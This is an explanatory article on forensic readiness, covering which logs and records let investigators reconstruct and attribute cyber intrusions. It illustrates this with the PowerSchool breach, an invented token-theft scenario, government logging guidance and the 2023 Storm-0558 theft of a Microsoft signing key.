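# Forensic readiness: the logs and evidence needed to attribute a cyber intrusion

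## What forensic readiness is and what attribution needs

Forensic readiness is an organisation's ability to make the most of digital evidence while keeping the cost of an investigation low. Before any intrusion, the organisation decides which events its computers will record, where the records are stored, how long they are kept and who can read them. Months later, an investigator may have to use whatever records survive to work out how an intruder got in, what they took and, if possible, who they were.

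Most of the surviving material is logs. A log is a time-stamped record of events that a system writes as they happen. A single entry may hold little more than an account name, an internet address and the time of a login. Telemetry is all the data that systems report about their own activity, including logs.

### Two aims and ten steps

The idea goes back to John Tan of the American security company @stake. Tan (2001), in *Forensic Readiness*, gave it two aims: to collect as much credible evidence as possible and to spend as little as possible on forensics during an incident. A record is more credible when a second, independent record agrees with it. Tan therefore wanted copies of all logs on a separate, secured server, where an intruder on the original machine would find them harder to alter. He also wanted every clock on the network synchronised, because evidence is more convincing when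 the victim's machine, the intrusion alarm and the log server all record the same time for an event.

Tan wrote that "what is not logged is lost", but added that disks and working hours are finite, and that a company that logs everything ends up with a mess nobody can manage. Keeping enough evidence therefore conflicts to some degree with keeping logs manageable, and most practical questions about logging are about how an organisation balances the two.

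For the cost side Tan drew on a contest he had helped to judge. The Honeynet Project, a group that sets out decoy computers in order to study the people who break into them, gave 13 entrants copies of the disks from a compromised machine and asked them to work out what had happened. Tan's paper sets about 2 hours of intruder time against 40 billable hours of investigation. His figure for the intruder came from an email that the project's Dave Dittrich sent while the judging was still going on. The final numbers, in the Honeynet Project's *Results of the Forensic Challenge*, are more lopsided: about half an hour for the intruder, and an average of 48 hours for each investigation, or 34 for each investigator. Lemos (2001), in *Digital sleuthing uncovers hacking costs*, also reported a stay of under half an hour, after a break-in that took less than a minute. (Later writers often credit the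 half hour and the 48 hours to Tan, whose own paper has neither.)

Entrants spent between 10 and 104 hours, and most stopped because they ran out of time, so a thorough investigation would probably have taken longer than the average. An intrusion detection system had monitored the decoy, but the organisers withheld its data from all the entrants. Tan, a practitioner, estimated that one timestamp from such an alarm could halve an 80-hour search by showing the investigator where on the disk to start looking. Nobody measured the saving, because the contest had no second group working with the alarm data.

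Rob Rowlingson, a researcher at the British defence technology company QinetiQ, turned Tan's advice for network engineers into a programme for a whole company. In his *A Ten Step Process for Forensic Readiness* (2004), the company first lists the situations in which it might need digital evidence, finds out which sources of it exist, and decides what to collect from them. It then sets up a way to gather evidence securely and in a form a court will admit, and a policy for storing it. In its daily operations, it aims its monitoring at major incidents, decides in advance what will trigger a full investigation, and trains staff to know their part in one. Finally, it writes up the case from the evidence and has lawyers review it before anyone acts.

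Rowlingson pointed out that a company might also need the same records to fight an employment claim, or to prove that an attack that seemed to come from its own machines came from an outsider who had taken them over. In SCL's *Forensic Readiness* (2004), an article for the Society for Computers and Law, he argued that in any of these cases the right evidence is unlikely to exist unless somebody has arranged for it. "If you wait until you know you have a problem, it's probably too late", he wrote. Businesses routinely discard information, and when an incident occurs, the people in charge damage or throw away evidence as they try to contain the incident and get the systems running again.

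According to *The New Zealand Hacker Case* (2005), a review of several computer crime cases, technicians responding to an intrusion typically found that nobody had prepared the network for an investigation. They could either spend extraordinary amounts of time and money collecting sound evidence or restore the network as fast as possible.

### Detecting, reconstructing and attributing

An organisation can use its records for detection, reconstruction and attribution. Detection means noticing that an intrusion is happening or has happened. Reconstruction means working out how the intruder entered, what they reached and what they copied. Attribution means establishing who carried out the intrusion, from the machines used, to a tracked group, to a person, organisation or state. An organisation that does one of these well may still do the others badly. A detection system can raise an alarm from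 a few seconds of data and discard the rest, but reconstruction needs complete records that go back far enough, and attribution needs details that somebody outside the organisation can match.

The theft of student records from PowerSchool, an American maker of school software, shows that an intruder can go unnoticed on a closely monitored network. According to CrowdStrike's *Interim Fact Sheet* (2025), PowerSchool already had the security company's monitoring software throughout its network, plus a round-the-clock threat-hunting service. The intruder logged in to a support portal with a real user's account, then used a built-in maintenance function to reach the student database. CrowdStrike found no malware and no access below the level of the web application, so monitoring software on the machines had little to detect. PowerSchool learned of the intrusion nine days after it began.

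The reconstruction went much better. CrowdStrike could date the first access to the database to 19:43:14 UTC on 19 December 2024 and the last activity to 06:31:18 on 28 December. The fact sheet lists one compromised account and five internet addresses, one of them tied to the removal of the data, but it doesn't name the person or group responsible.

Those nine days are the intrusion's dwell time, the time between an intruder's first access and its discovery. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the annual report of Google's incident response firm, gives a median of 14 days for the cases the firm investigated in 2025, and 122 days for espionage cases. Victims discovered 52% of the intrusions themselves, outsiders such as the police or security companies alerted them to 34%, and the attackers revealed the remaining 14%, usually in a ransom note. So in nearly half of these cases the victim's own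 detection had not worked in time, and investigators had to rely on records that no one had read.

The retention period is how long an organisation keeps a record before deleting or overwriting it. If the dwell time is longer than the retention period, the records of the beginning of the intrusion are gone. *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of the Mandiant findings (Kutscher, 2026), mentions intruders who stayed for nearly 400 days in networks where keeping logs for 90 days is a standard policy.

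Measured dwell time depends on which evidence survives, because an investigator can only count from the earliest trace. SecurityWeek's *PowerSchool Portal Compromised Months Before Massive Data Breach* (2025) describes a later report in which CrowdStrike found that someone had used the same stolen credentials on the PowerSchool portal between 16 August and 17 September 2024. CrowdStrike did not have enough evidence to tell whether this was the December intruder. If it was, the dwell time was 134 days instead of nine.

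### The levels of attribution

In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, an essay for Stanford's Hoover Institution, Lin separates three answers to the question of who carried out an attack: the machine it came from, the person who pressed the keys, and the party ultimately responsible, such as an employer, a gang or a government. Which answer matters depends on the purpose. The machine's address is enough to block traffic, but a prosecutor needs a defendant, and a foreign ministry needs to know whether a state gave the order.

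Security companies mostly attribute intrusions at a level between the machine and the person. They group intrusions that share tools, servers and habits into a cluster, which they label and track without knowing the names of the people behind it. Google's analysts assign clusters numbers with the prefix UNC, for "uncategorised", and are cautious about merging them. In 2025, attackers tracked as UNC6040 persuaded employees by phone to give access to their companies' cloud data. The extortion notes came so much later that the analysts track the extortion separately, as UNC6240. Different firms' labels don't always match either. Others have treated UNC5221 as the same actor as Silk Typhoon, a group known from public reporting, but Mandiant notes that Google's analysts currently do not. A group name in a news story is therefore a judgement about which intrusions are similar, and another competent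 team may group them differently.

A victim's own records usually stop at the lower levels of attribution, as an invented case from Lin illustrates. Someone attacks a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco, and its logs show the address of a machine in Arkansas. The machine belongs to Karen, who is 84 and knows nothing about the attack. Investigators need a subpoena for her internet provider's customer records to identify her, and then a warrant for her computer, where they may find malware that contacts an address in Greece. The person at the keyboard in Greece is George, a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group whose leader is friends with a Russian intelligence officer. The victim's logs contain only the first hop. Every later step depends on a record that belongs to someone else, often in another jurisdiction, and no log can establish on whose behalf George was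 acting.

Lin points out that the rhythm of someone's typing may be unique, but investigators can't identify the typist without a database of known typists to compare it with. Without one, they can only use the rhythm to link two intrusions to the same person.

Attribution can go much further when evidence from outside the intrusion is available. Lin's worked example is Mandiant's 2013 report on a group it called APT1, which had spied on a broad range of victims since 2006. The intrusions yielded IP addresses, file fingerprints and malicious emails. Mandiant connected these to address blocks belonging to providers in Shanghai, to keyboards set to simplified Chinese, and to domain registration details, which led to online personas but not to confirmed real names. To link the group to the Chinese state, Mandiant used a different kind of evidence: the location, mission and recruitment of the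 Chinese army's Unit 61398, and a memo about a special fibre-optic line from the state telecoms company. Mandiant was highly confident of the match, but conceded that another secret organisation with the same resources and mission could have been operating right outside the unit's gates.

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, generalise from cases like this. They divide attribution into a tactical level (how the intrusion worked), an operational level (the attack's overall design and the attacker's profile) and a strategic level (who is responsible, and why). They expect uncertainty to grow from the tactical to the strategic level, as forensic facts give way to hypotheses and political judgement. They also argue that attribution is a matter of degree, contrary to the common view that it either succeeds or fails. If they are right, a victim's logs can be worth keeping even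 if they do not identify anyone. Another party can match an exact time, an address and a file fingerprint against its own records, but without these details outside evidence cannot be linked to the intrusion.

### From an event to linked evidence

An intruder's action has to pass through six stages before it can count as evidence. A failure at one stage usually can't be corrected later. For example, if no system logged the action, careful work afterward can't recover the missing entry.

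1. The event has to produce a record. Many of the routers and remote-access gateways at the edge of a network cannot run the monitoring software that companies install on laptops and servers. Kutscher describes espionage groups that plant a backdoor called BRICKSTORM in the memory of such devices, often leaving investigators with little to confirm that anyone was there.

2. Someone has to collect the record, which in practice means copying it off the machine that wrote it. Edge devices have very little storage of their own. If nobody forwards their logs to a central server, the few entries that fit on the device are all an investigator will get.

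3. The organisation has to keep it. PowerSchool's portal records reached back to August 2024, but the logs of the student database did not, and so CrowdStrike could not determine whether the August visitor had opened any student data.

4. It has to stay intact. An intruder who controls a machine can alter the logs on it, and no malice is even necessary: Tan warned that an ordinary backup can overwrite the times at which files were last opened, some of the most valuable traces on a disk. Courts add requirements of their own about who has held the evidence since.

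5. Investigators have to be able to retrieve it. The Honeynet Project entrants spent days on a disk while the alarm data sat out of their reach. In their case that was a rule of the game, but access can also depend on what a customer has paid for, which became the complaint in 2023, after intruders had used a stolen Microsoft signing key to get into customers' mailboxes.

6. Somebody has to link it to other records. A victim may have the attacker's address and the exact second, and the internet provider may be willing to help, and the trail can still end there. Some providers put many customers behind a single shared address, Lin notes, and may then be unable to work out which of them it was.

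## Which records let investigators reconstruct and attribute an intrusion

An intruder who logs in with a stolen password, runs a program and copies a folder to a server abroad leaves separate records on several computer systems. Nobody designed those records to fit together, so an investigator has to combine them, and needs to know what each kind contains and which details appear in more than one.

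### Logins and programs

Identity logs come from the servers that check passwords and other credentials. They typically record the account name, time, source address, method (such as a password or security key) and outcome of each login attempt. Investigators can use them to work out which account the intruder used and when it first showed unusual activity. Software also logs in, so investigators need more than employees' login records. *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion*, a 2025 guide by a group of national cyber agencies, lists separate Microsoft sign-in logs for people, for programs working in the background on a person's behalf, and for applications with their own accounts.

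A successful login shows that somebody had valid credentials, but not who used them. An intruder can also use an account without appearing in the identity logs. After a login, the service usually gives the user's browser an access token, which the service then accepts as proof of identity. An intruder who copies the token can use the account without logging in, and the latest login on record is then the real user's.

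Endpoint records come from monitoring software on laptops and servers, and show what the intruder did on a particular machine. Process records are among the most useful. They log each program as it starts, with its location on the disk, the account that ran it, the program that launched it, and its arguments (the instructions that follow the program's name on the command line).

Command-line arguments matter most when intruders use tools already on the computer, a practice known as living off the land. *Best practices for event logging and threat detection*, published in 2024 by the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from eight other countries, gives the example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group. It used ntdsutil, a Windows maintenance tool, to copy the file containing a network's usernames and hashed passwords. Administrators also run ntdsutil for ordinary reasons,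 so a record that it ran is weak evidence of an intrusion without the arguments, which would show it copying the password file. Windows leaves the arguments out of its own process records unless someone changes a setting.

Endpoint records cover only machines that can run the monitoring software. They also show little of what happens inside a web application, which is how the PowerSchool intruder escaped notice.

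### Network traffic

A flow record summarises a connection between two machines. It gives their addresses and port numbers, the start and end times, and the number of bytes and packets (the small chunks into which computers divide their traffic) that passed between them. It does not include the content of the traffic, so an investigator can learn that a file server sent 40 GB to an unfamiliar address on a Sunday night, but not what the data was.

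Busy routers often record only a sample of packets, such as 1 in 1,000. Suppose a router records each packet with probability p, independently of the others. It misses any one packet with probability 1 − p, and all n packets of a flow with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that it records at least one is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

At a sampling rate of 1 in 1,000 packets, a backdoor that exchanges 20 packets with its controller has about a 2% chance of appearing in the records. A flow needs 693 packets to have an even chance of appearing. A 1 GB transfer takes around 670,000 full-size packets, so the chance of missing it entirely is practically zero. Sampled records can therefore reveal a bulk theft, but the absence of backdoor traffic in them is very weak evidence that a machine had no backdoor.

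Repeated traffic is more likely to be sampled. If the same backdoor exchanges 20 packets every hour for a week, or 3,360 packets in total, the chance of sampling at least one is about 97%. But a single sampled packet gives an investigator little more than a time and a pair of addresses, and would be easy to overlook unless the outside address was already under suspicion.

DNS, the system that translates domain names into numerical internet addresses, can produce logs of which names a machine looked up. If another victim reports a malicious domain, an investigator can search these logs for every machine that looked it up. However, a lookup doesn't prove that the machine connected, and malware that already contains a numerical address needs no lookup. Knowing which program made the query also helps. *Guidance on digital forensics and protective monitoring specifications*, which Britain's National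 Cyber Security Centre published in 2025 for makers of network equipment, lists the program among the details a device should log.

Many organisations send their employees' web traffic through a proxy, a server that relays requests to outside sites. Its logs can show which user requested which page and how much data went out. But most web traffic is encrypted, and a proxy that doesn't decrypt it records little beyond the site's name. The logs also omit any traffic that bypasses the proxy.

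Full packet capture records the traffic itself and would settle many of these questions, but it is too expensive to store for long. US federal rules from 2021 required agencies to capture packets and keep them for 72 hours. Nextgov's *CISA Tells Agencies What to Prioritize to Meet Cybersecurity Log Mandate* (2023) pointed out that an agency was unlikely to detect a breach within that window, so the packets' forensic value did not always justify the cost. With a dwell time of 14 days, the median in Mandiant's 2025 cases, packets from the original break-in would have been deleted 11 days before the breach was detected.

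### Cloud services and applications

Investigators need to distinguish between two kinds of events that cloud services produce. A control-plane event records a change to a cloud system's configuration, such as creating an account or granting a permission. A data-plane event records access to the data itself, such as reading a file or an email.

An investigator can use control-plane events to see how an intruder gained power over the system, for example through a new administrator account, an extra access key, or a storage folder opened to the public. These events are relatively few, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend logging all of them. But they can't show whether the intruder then opened any data. Investigators need data-plane events for that, and these are far more numerous because ordinary software may read thousands of files an hour. Even a complete set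 of data-plane events shows only that an account read certain files, not where the contents went afterwards.

How much of the logging a customer controls depends on the service. A company that rents bare virtual machines does much of the logging itself, while one that rents a finished product, such as an email service, depends largely on the records the provider offers, and for some events there are none.

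Application audit logs record what users do inside a particular program, such as opening a message, searching a mailbox, sharing a document or exporting an archive. They are often the best evidence of what an intruder looked at. MailItemsAccessed, a Microsoft audit event for access to individual emails, was crucial to discovering the 2023 intrusion described in the next section. But an application can only log what passes through it, so its log may have no entry if someone copies the database file straight from the server's disk. Log quality also varies a lot, and *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion* warns that an application may have its own log format or no logging at all.

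### Network devices, memory and disks

Routers, firewalls and remote-access gateways handle an organisation's traffic, which makes them attractive to intruders, and many of them log poorly. The NCSC and its partners say a device should record its own logins with their session identifiers, program starts, file changes, configuration changes with the old and new values, attempts to clear the logs, and visits by the manufacturer's technical support. These records could show whether an intruder passed through the device and whether they took it over.

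The agencies also ask that devices send a regular "heartbeat" message, even when there is nothing else to report. It contains the software version, the time of the last reboot, the device's unique identifier and a digest (a short fingerprint computed from the data) of the current configuration. Heartbeats let an investigator distinguish a period without events from one when logging was off, and a changed digest reveals a changed configuration even if no log entry describes the change. A backdoor that exists only in memory and doesn't alter the configuration would not affect the digest.

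To find such a backdoor, investigators usually need a memory image, a copy of what the device is holding in memory at that moment, which can include running programs, open connections and active user sessions. Most of this disappears when the device restarts, so an engineer who reboots a suspicious gateway to fix it may destroy the best evidence. Data on the disk survives a restart, and a disk image can contain the intruder's files, the remains of deleted ones and any local logs. Because a memory image shows a single moment and a disk image mostly shows the latest state of each file, both work best alongside logs that recorded earlier events.

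Collecting either image from a network device can be hard because manufacturers often lock their products down. The NCSC says in its guidance that owners should be able to decrypt and inspect the stored data, with the manufacturer's help if necessary. It acknowledges that intruders could also use a tool for copying memory, so it wants strong access controls and a log entry whenever anyone collects the memory. Many manufacturers have yet to build such features. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Calls on Vendors to Embed ‘Forensic Observability’ in Network Devices* reports that the NCSC has since answered their objections, including that the work is too difficult and that customers would react badly.

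### The details that link records

An investigator can join two records only if they share a value. A few fields supply most of these shared values and most of what an outside party could match against its own data.

**Time.** Every log entry needs a time that investigators can compare with other clocks. Without one, they can't tell whether a login came before or after a file was copied, and an internet provider can't look up who was using an address. *Logging Recommendations for Internet-Facing Servers* (Durand, Gashinsky and colleagues, 2011) recommends times accurate to the second, from a traceable source and preferably in UTC, since a note of the local time zone can get lost when a report is passed on. The 2024 multinational guide calls milliseconds ideal. O'Reilly (2018), in *Approaches to Address the Availability of Information in Criminal Investigations*, argues that a clock can be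 wrong as long as the error is constant, because investigators can calculate the offset and correct for it. They can't do this if the clock drifted by an unknown amount months ago.

**Source address and port.** Internet providers could once identify a customer from an address alone. Then addresses in the older format, IPv4, ran out, and providers began to put many customers behind one address. To keep their traffic apart, the provider's equipment gives each connection its own port number and records which customer has which port. A website receives both the shared address and the port, but if it logs only the address, the provider may have hundreds or thousands of candidates. If the website also logs the port and the exact time, the provider can look up the customer who had that port at that moment, as long as it has kept its own records. The time has to be exact because some providers reassign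 a port to another customer almost immediately.

RFC 6302, by Durand and colleagues, made logging the source port a formal recommendation of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. Seven years later, O'Reilly found that logging the port was still the exception. Only one of the common server products he examined did so by default, although the port would usually add about six bytes to each entry. Many operators did not know that the port mattered, and some feared that a new log format would break the tools that read their logs.

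Providers could make up for this by recording every destination their customers contact. O'Reilly cites an estimate of 150 MB of logs per customer per month, or about 150 terabytes a month for a provider with a million customers, and such records also raise privacy concerns. They might still not identify the right customer, because several customers behind the same address may have been visiting the same popular site. So there is no good substitute for the website's record of the port. Even that record leads only to a subscriber, who may be another victim, like Karen in Lin's example.

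A **session or token identifier** is a label that a service attaches to everything a user does after a particular login. Without it, investigators have to group actions by account, address and time. That method fails when an employee and an intruder use the same account on the same afternoon, as happens after a token theft.

**Application identifier and user agent.** An application identifier shows which registered program made a request. Without it, an intruder's download tool can look like the employee's mail program. The user agent is a line of text that describes the browser or other program making the request, such as a version of Edge on Windows. An intruder can put anything there, so it proves little on its own. A change within one session, such as from a Windows browser to a Python script, is more useful and deserves a closer look. Some intruders also reuse an odd user agent for months,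 which can help analysts link several intrusions to one group.

A **file hash** is a digest of a file's contents. Two organisations can compare hashes without sharing the files themselves, and if the hashes match, they almost certainly have the same file. A matching filename is much weaker evidence because the intruder chose the name. Even a slight change to a file produces a completely different hash, so files with different hashes may still have the same author.

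### An invented intrusion in five records

Dana works for an engineering company. One morning she logs in as usual, and malware on her laptop copies the token that keeps her logged in. The company later finds these five entries. All the names, numbers and addresses are invented.

| Time (UTC) | Log | Entry | Link to the other records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:02 | Identity | Dana logs in from 203.0.113.24, using Edge on Windows. The service opens session S-71. | Session S-71 |
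| 13:47 | Token requests | Session S-71 requests access to the company's cloud from 198.51.100.9, port 41822. The user agent is a Python script. The service issues token T-305. | Session S-71, token T-305 |
| 13:52 | Cloud control plane | Token T-305 creates virtual machine VM-9 at internal address 10.0.4.17, with permission to read the design archive. | Token T-305, VM-9, address 10.0.4.17 |
| 14:03–14:31 | Cloud data plane | VM-9 reads 412 files from the archive, 38 GB in all. | VM-9 |
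| 14:12–14:58 | Network flow | 10.0.4.17 sends 39 GB to 192.0.2.77. | Address 10.0.4.17 |

Together, the entries show that Dana's session moved to a new address and program after almost six hours, obtained a token, and created a virtual machine that read 412 design files while sending a similar amount of data to an outside server. No single entry would prove much, because the login is normal, companies create virtual machines every day, and 39 GB might be a backup.

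Two conclusions are still inferences. The flow record doesn't include the content of the transfer, so the match between 38 GB read and 39 GB sent makes it very likely, but not certain, that the design files left the network. Dana also could have run the script herself through a connection that hid her address. Investigators would naturally check her laptop's process records next, because they might settle this by showing the malware.

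If the company had never switched on data-plane logging, the fourth entry wouldn't exist. Investigators could still trace the session to VM-9, and VM-9 to the outside server, but they wouldn't know which files the intruder took. If the archive held 900 GB, the company might have to treat all of it as exposed. It couldn't even conclude that the intruder took at most 39 GB of designs, because the files could have been compressed before they were sent. The claim that any design files left at all would be much weaker, because VM-9 had permission to read the archive but no record would show that it did.

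The evidence about who did it is unaffected, because the two outside addresses, the port and the script's user agent are all in the remaining entries. The company can still take them to the providers concerned. If the flow record were missing instead, the company would know exactly which files the intruder read, but it could not show that the files left its network, and it would lose the address of the receiving server. A gap in the logs can therefore badly damage the reconstruction without affecting attribution, or do some harm to both.

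### Which logs governments recommend

Governments have published several sets of logging priorities, and they differ. The 2024 multinational guide ranks 16 log sources for an ordinary company network. Critical systems and data stores come first, followed by internet-facing services and identity servers. User computers are tenth and DNS services thirteenth. *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion*, published a year later, ranks endpoint detection records first and network devices second, ahead of Microsoft's domain controllers (the servers that check logins on a Windows network). Cloud platforms are eighth and databases tenth.

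Much of the difference comes from what each list is for. The 2024 guide ranks systems by the likelihood of an attack and the harm it would do. The 2025 list covers which records to feed into a SIEM, a platform that searches logs and raises alerts. It describes its order as loose and strongly discourages using the platform to store all logs.

An organisation that ignored this advice and kept only what the 2025 list prioritises could have too little evidence after a theft. For firewalls, the agencies want every refused incoming connection logged but mark accepted ones as optional, although an intruder who gets in through a firewall does so on an accepted connection. For files in Amazon's cloud storage, they list requests to read a file as "Errors Only", which omits the successful reads made by a thief with working credentials. The same table includes Amazon's server access logs in full, which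 may also capture those reads, and for Microsoft's cloud storage the agencies ask for both reads and writes. Prioritising refused connections and failed reads is reasonable for raising alerts, since a stream of every accepted connection and successful read could overwhelm analysts, but it is a poor choice for reconstructing an intrusion.

The 2024 guide's list of details that each event should capture also omits the source port, which RFC 6302 had recommended logging 13 years earlier. The list includes source and destination addresses, session identifiers, user identifiers and commands. The guide takes it from *M-21-31*, the 2021 memorandum in which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set logging rules for federal agencies.

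The budget office rescinded the 2021 rules in May 2026 and replaced them with *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026). In that memorandum, Vought told civilian agencies that keeping vast amounts of data without a clear use had proved neither feasible nor cost-effective for most of them. He listed 11 activities that the logs must support, including identifying the account behind an action, finding which items someone accessed or destroyed, working out how the attackers got in, and determining how much data an incident affected. The address details now explicitly include ports. The memorandum's approach is close to Rowlingson's of 2004, which also began with the situations in which an organisation would need evidence.

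None of the 11 activities is identifying who was behind an attack. But after a known or suspected compromise, agencies must give their logs on request to the FBI and to CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency. This division of labour seems sensible because an agency's own records rarely lead beyond the first outside address.

The new rules also allow some blind spots. To reach the level that Vought calls "Advanced", an agency must inventory at least 90% of a system's equipment and software and have searchable logs for at least 90% of that inventory. An agency could therefore meet both minimums with searchable logs for only 81% of the system. At the first level, the minimums are 70% and 50%, so searchable logs could cover only 35% of the system.

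In August 2026, CISA published its Logging Reference Architecture, a guide to putting the memorandum into practice. Edwards (2026), in *CISA Issues Logging Reference Architecture*, reported that agencies had until 18 November to submit their plans. The guide focuses more on whether logs are usable than on ranking sources. According to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*, CISA warns that a fully connected source can still be useless in an incident if its data arrives late, lacks key details or has unreliable timestamps, or if software has condensed its logs into summaries that prove inadequate in an investigation. CISA also treats the output of AI log-analysis tools as derived data, which agencies should keep linked to the original records.

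AI systems are now a log source too. Barmettler (2026), in *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started*, writes that agencies should record users' prompts, system prompts, model outputs, and the decisions and actions of AI agents. (His employer sells assessments of agencies' readiness for the new rules, so it has an interest in making them sound demanding.)

All this guidance rests on the belief that missing logs often spoil investigations, which is very plausible, but the guides offer little measurement of it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that an absence of historical logs will "frequently" harm the response to an incident, but they give no percentage. O'Reilly reports a survey, from 2018 or earlier, in which 90% of respondents said they regularly ran into the narrower problem of shared addresses when trying to attribute crimes.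 The survey figure doesn't show how many cases failed because of it.

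## The 2023 theft of a Microsoft signing key: what the logs showed and what was missing

In May and June 2023, intruders broke into the Microsoft mailboxes of 22 organisations, and into 503 related personal accounts, without using anyone's password. They had a stolen Microsoft signing key, the secret cryptographic key that makes access tokens valid, so they could forge a token for almost any mailbox they chose. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558. (In August 2024 it renamed the group Antique Typhoon.)

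The fullest public account of the theft is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a panel of US officials and private-sector security experts, spoke to 20 organisations, including Microsoft, the FBI and several rival cloud providers. It relied on Microsoft for much of what it reports about the company's investigation.

The victims included Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China, and Congressman Don Bacon. The intruders had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. They breached only 22 organisations, although the key could open essentially any account on Microsoft's business mail service. Microsoft believes the group limited its targets partly to avoid detection.

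### How a consumer key opened business mailboxes

When someone logs in, an identity service issues a token and signs it with a private key. The mail service checks the signature with the matching public key and accepts the token if the signature is valid. Anyone who has the private key can forge tokens that pass this check.

Microsoft made this key in 2016 to sign tokens for personal accounts, such as Hotmail. Business accounts have separate keys, so the consumer key should not have worked for them. According to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), the company began in 2018 to publish the public keys for both kinds of account in one list, to help applications that served both. Its code library for checking tokens tested whether a signature was genuine, but not whether the key was the right kind for the account. Developers switched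 the mail system to the shared list in 2022 and wrongly assumed that the library did both checks, so from then on a token signed with a consumer key could open a business mailbox.

Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. But the company replaced its consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them that year after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process. It had no automatic alert to warn staff that a key was getting old.

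Forgery also removes some of the evidence investigators usually rely on. After an ordinary token theft, the identity logs still contain a real login, even if it is the victim's own. Storm-0558 forged its own tokens, so no real login had to come first, and the clearest trace in a customer's records was the mail access itself.

### The log and the rule that caught the intruders

Microsoft's mail service writes a data-plane audit event called MailItemsAccessed when a program accesses the contents of a mailbox. The event's fields include the user, the address of the client computer, a description of the program, and a session identifier, according to Microsoft's guidance on investigating compromised accounts.

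The level of detail in the log depends on how the program gets the mail. If it opens a single message, which Microsoft calls a bind, the log records that message's identifier. The service combines all the binds within two minutes into one entry. If a desktop version of Outlook copies a whole folder to a computer, which Microsoft calls a sync, the log records only the folder, and Microsoft advises investigators to assume that the intruder has everything in it. The log can't show what happens to the copies afterwards, because someone can read them offline.

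A bind shows that a program fetched a message, but not whether anyone read it. The service also discards repeat entries for the same message within an hour, unless a detail such as the address or session has changed. In an older version of the guidance, *Investigate compromised email accounts using Purview Audit (Premium)*, Microsoft warned of a more serious gap. The company sometimes throttled a mailbox, which left binds unrecorded.

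The State Department had this log because it had bought one of Microsoft's more expensive licences. Its security analysts, who had three years' experience of odd mailbox activity, used the log to list every application that normally opened mail in the department. They wrote rules that raised an alert when activity departed from this pattern, including one named "Big Yellow Taxi". The analysts had never heard of the stolen key, but such rules don't require any knowledge of the intruder, such as a list of suspicious addresses.

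State Department analysts first noticed something odd on 15 June 2023, and Big Yellow Taxi produced several alerts the next day. CISA and the FBI reported in *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023) that the entries had an application identifier that did not normally appear in the department's mail records. The activity could have been innocent, and the rule had raised false alarms before. State rated the alert as moderate but investigated it, and contacted Microsoft on Friday 16 June, the day of the alerts. By the end of the holiday weekend, it had found that an intruder had accessed six accounts, some of them belonging to people preparing Secretary of State Antony Blinken's trip to Beijing.

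CISA and the FBI said they knew of no audit log other than MailItemsAccessed that would have detected the activity. But the log would not have been enough without the detection rule. The Board heard that few organisations analysed MailItemsAccessed in any depth, because it produces so much data, and that smaller ones would struggle to do so.

Relying on a single log is risky because a careful intruder might learn to avoid it. Microsoft's (2023) technical analysis of the attack described Storm-0558 as keenly aware of its targets' logging policies. CISA therefore tried to reproduce the intrusion. It didn't have the stolen key and couldn't forge tokens, so it generated its own through Microsoft's webmail and used them to fetch mail through the same programming interface as the intruders. Investigators later examined the intruders' tools and confirmed that CISA's version was accurate except for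 the forgery. CISA concluded that Storm-0558 could not have avoided generating MailItemsAccessed data.

That is strong evidence about this method of taking mail, though not about every possible method. It also makes the other victims' position more frustrating, because Microsoft could record this kind of action but hadn't kept the records for customers without the right licence.

### What Commerce and the British victims couldn't see

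On 23 June, a week after the State Department discovered the intrusion, Microsoft told the Commerce Department that Commerce was also a victim. Commerce asked for the logs. Microsoft switched on more detailed logging, but this captured only activity from then on. Microsoft could not supply the earlier MailItemsAccessed records because it had never collected them for Commerce.

Microsoft told Commerce that some of its information came from logs that only its internal teams could access, and which they used to monitor intruders. Commerce also wanted these logs, so that it could make its own assessment and check whether the intruders had affected any of its bureaus. Microsoft shared portions of the department's ordinary audit logs and some internet addresses to search for. The Board found that these incomplete data prevented Commerce from fully assessing the damage.

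Commerce had reason to want to check Microsoft's account. Microsoft first reported that Storm-0558 had accessed and taken the department's data on 21 June, but audit logs that Microsoft later provided showed access on 6 June, 15 days earlier. A department that relied on the first date would have left those 15 days out of its search for harm.

The same group used the same key against the same mail service at both departments, but the departments ended up with very different evidence. State could study the pattern of access itself, and quickly saw from the choice of mailboxes that the intruders were interested in the Beijing trip. Commerce collected the affected users' devices, suspended use of the affected mailboxes and watched for new activity, but it depended on Microsoft for evidence of past activity.

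Without detailed logs, Britain's NCSC could not verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity. Following Microsoft's initial advice, the agency wrongly suspected that the intruders were stealing tokens from people's devices, particularly iPhones and iPads, and spent the first two days of its investigation gathering as many devices as it could. Microsoft initially reported three affected British accounts to the agency and later found more victims. The number of emails taken from British organisations is still unknown.

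State had the logs, and Microsoft still began by assuming that someone had stolen tokens or passwords in one of the usual ways, so it's hard to say whether better logs would have done much to correct that theory. MailItemsAccessed could show that an unusual application was opening mail, but not that its token was forged. The Board also noted that the logs available to customers didn't show how the tokens in this intrusion were related, which made the tokens difficult to follow.

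People with personal accounts had almost nothing to check. Only Microsoft could identify most of the victims, and some of those it warned mistook the warnings for spam. Microsoft first contacted Don Bacon by email, telling him to change his password. He thought the email looked fraudulent, so he changed the password without using the link, and learned of the intrusion from the FBI a month later.

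### The wrong key as a marker

Microsoft discovered the forgery by comparing two sets of its own records. Its analysts searched the company's logs for the tokens that should have produced the authentication data the intruders used in the mail service, and found none. They began to suspect that someone was making tokens with a stolen business key, and on 26 June they found that the key was a consumer one.

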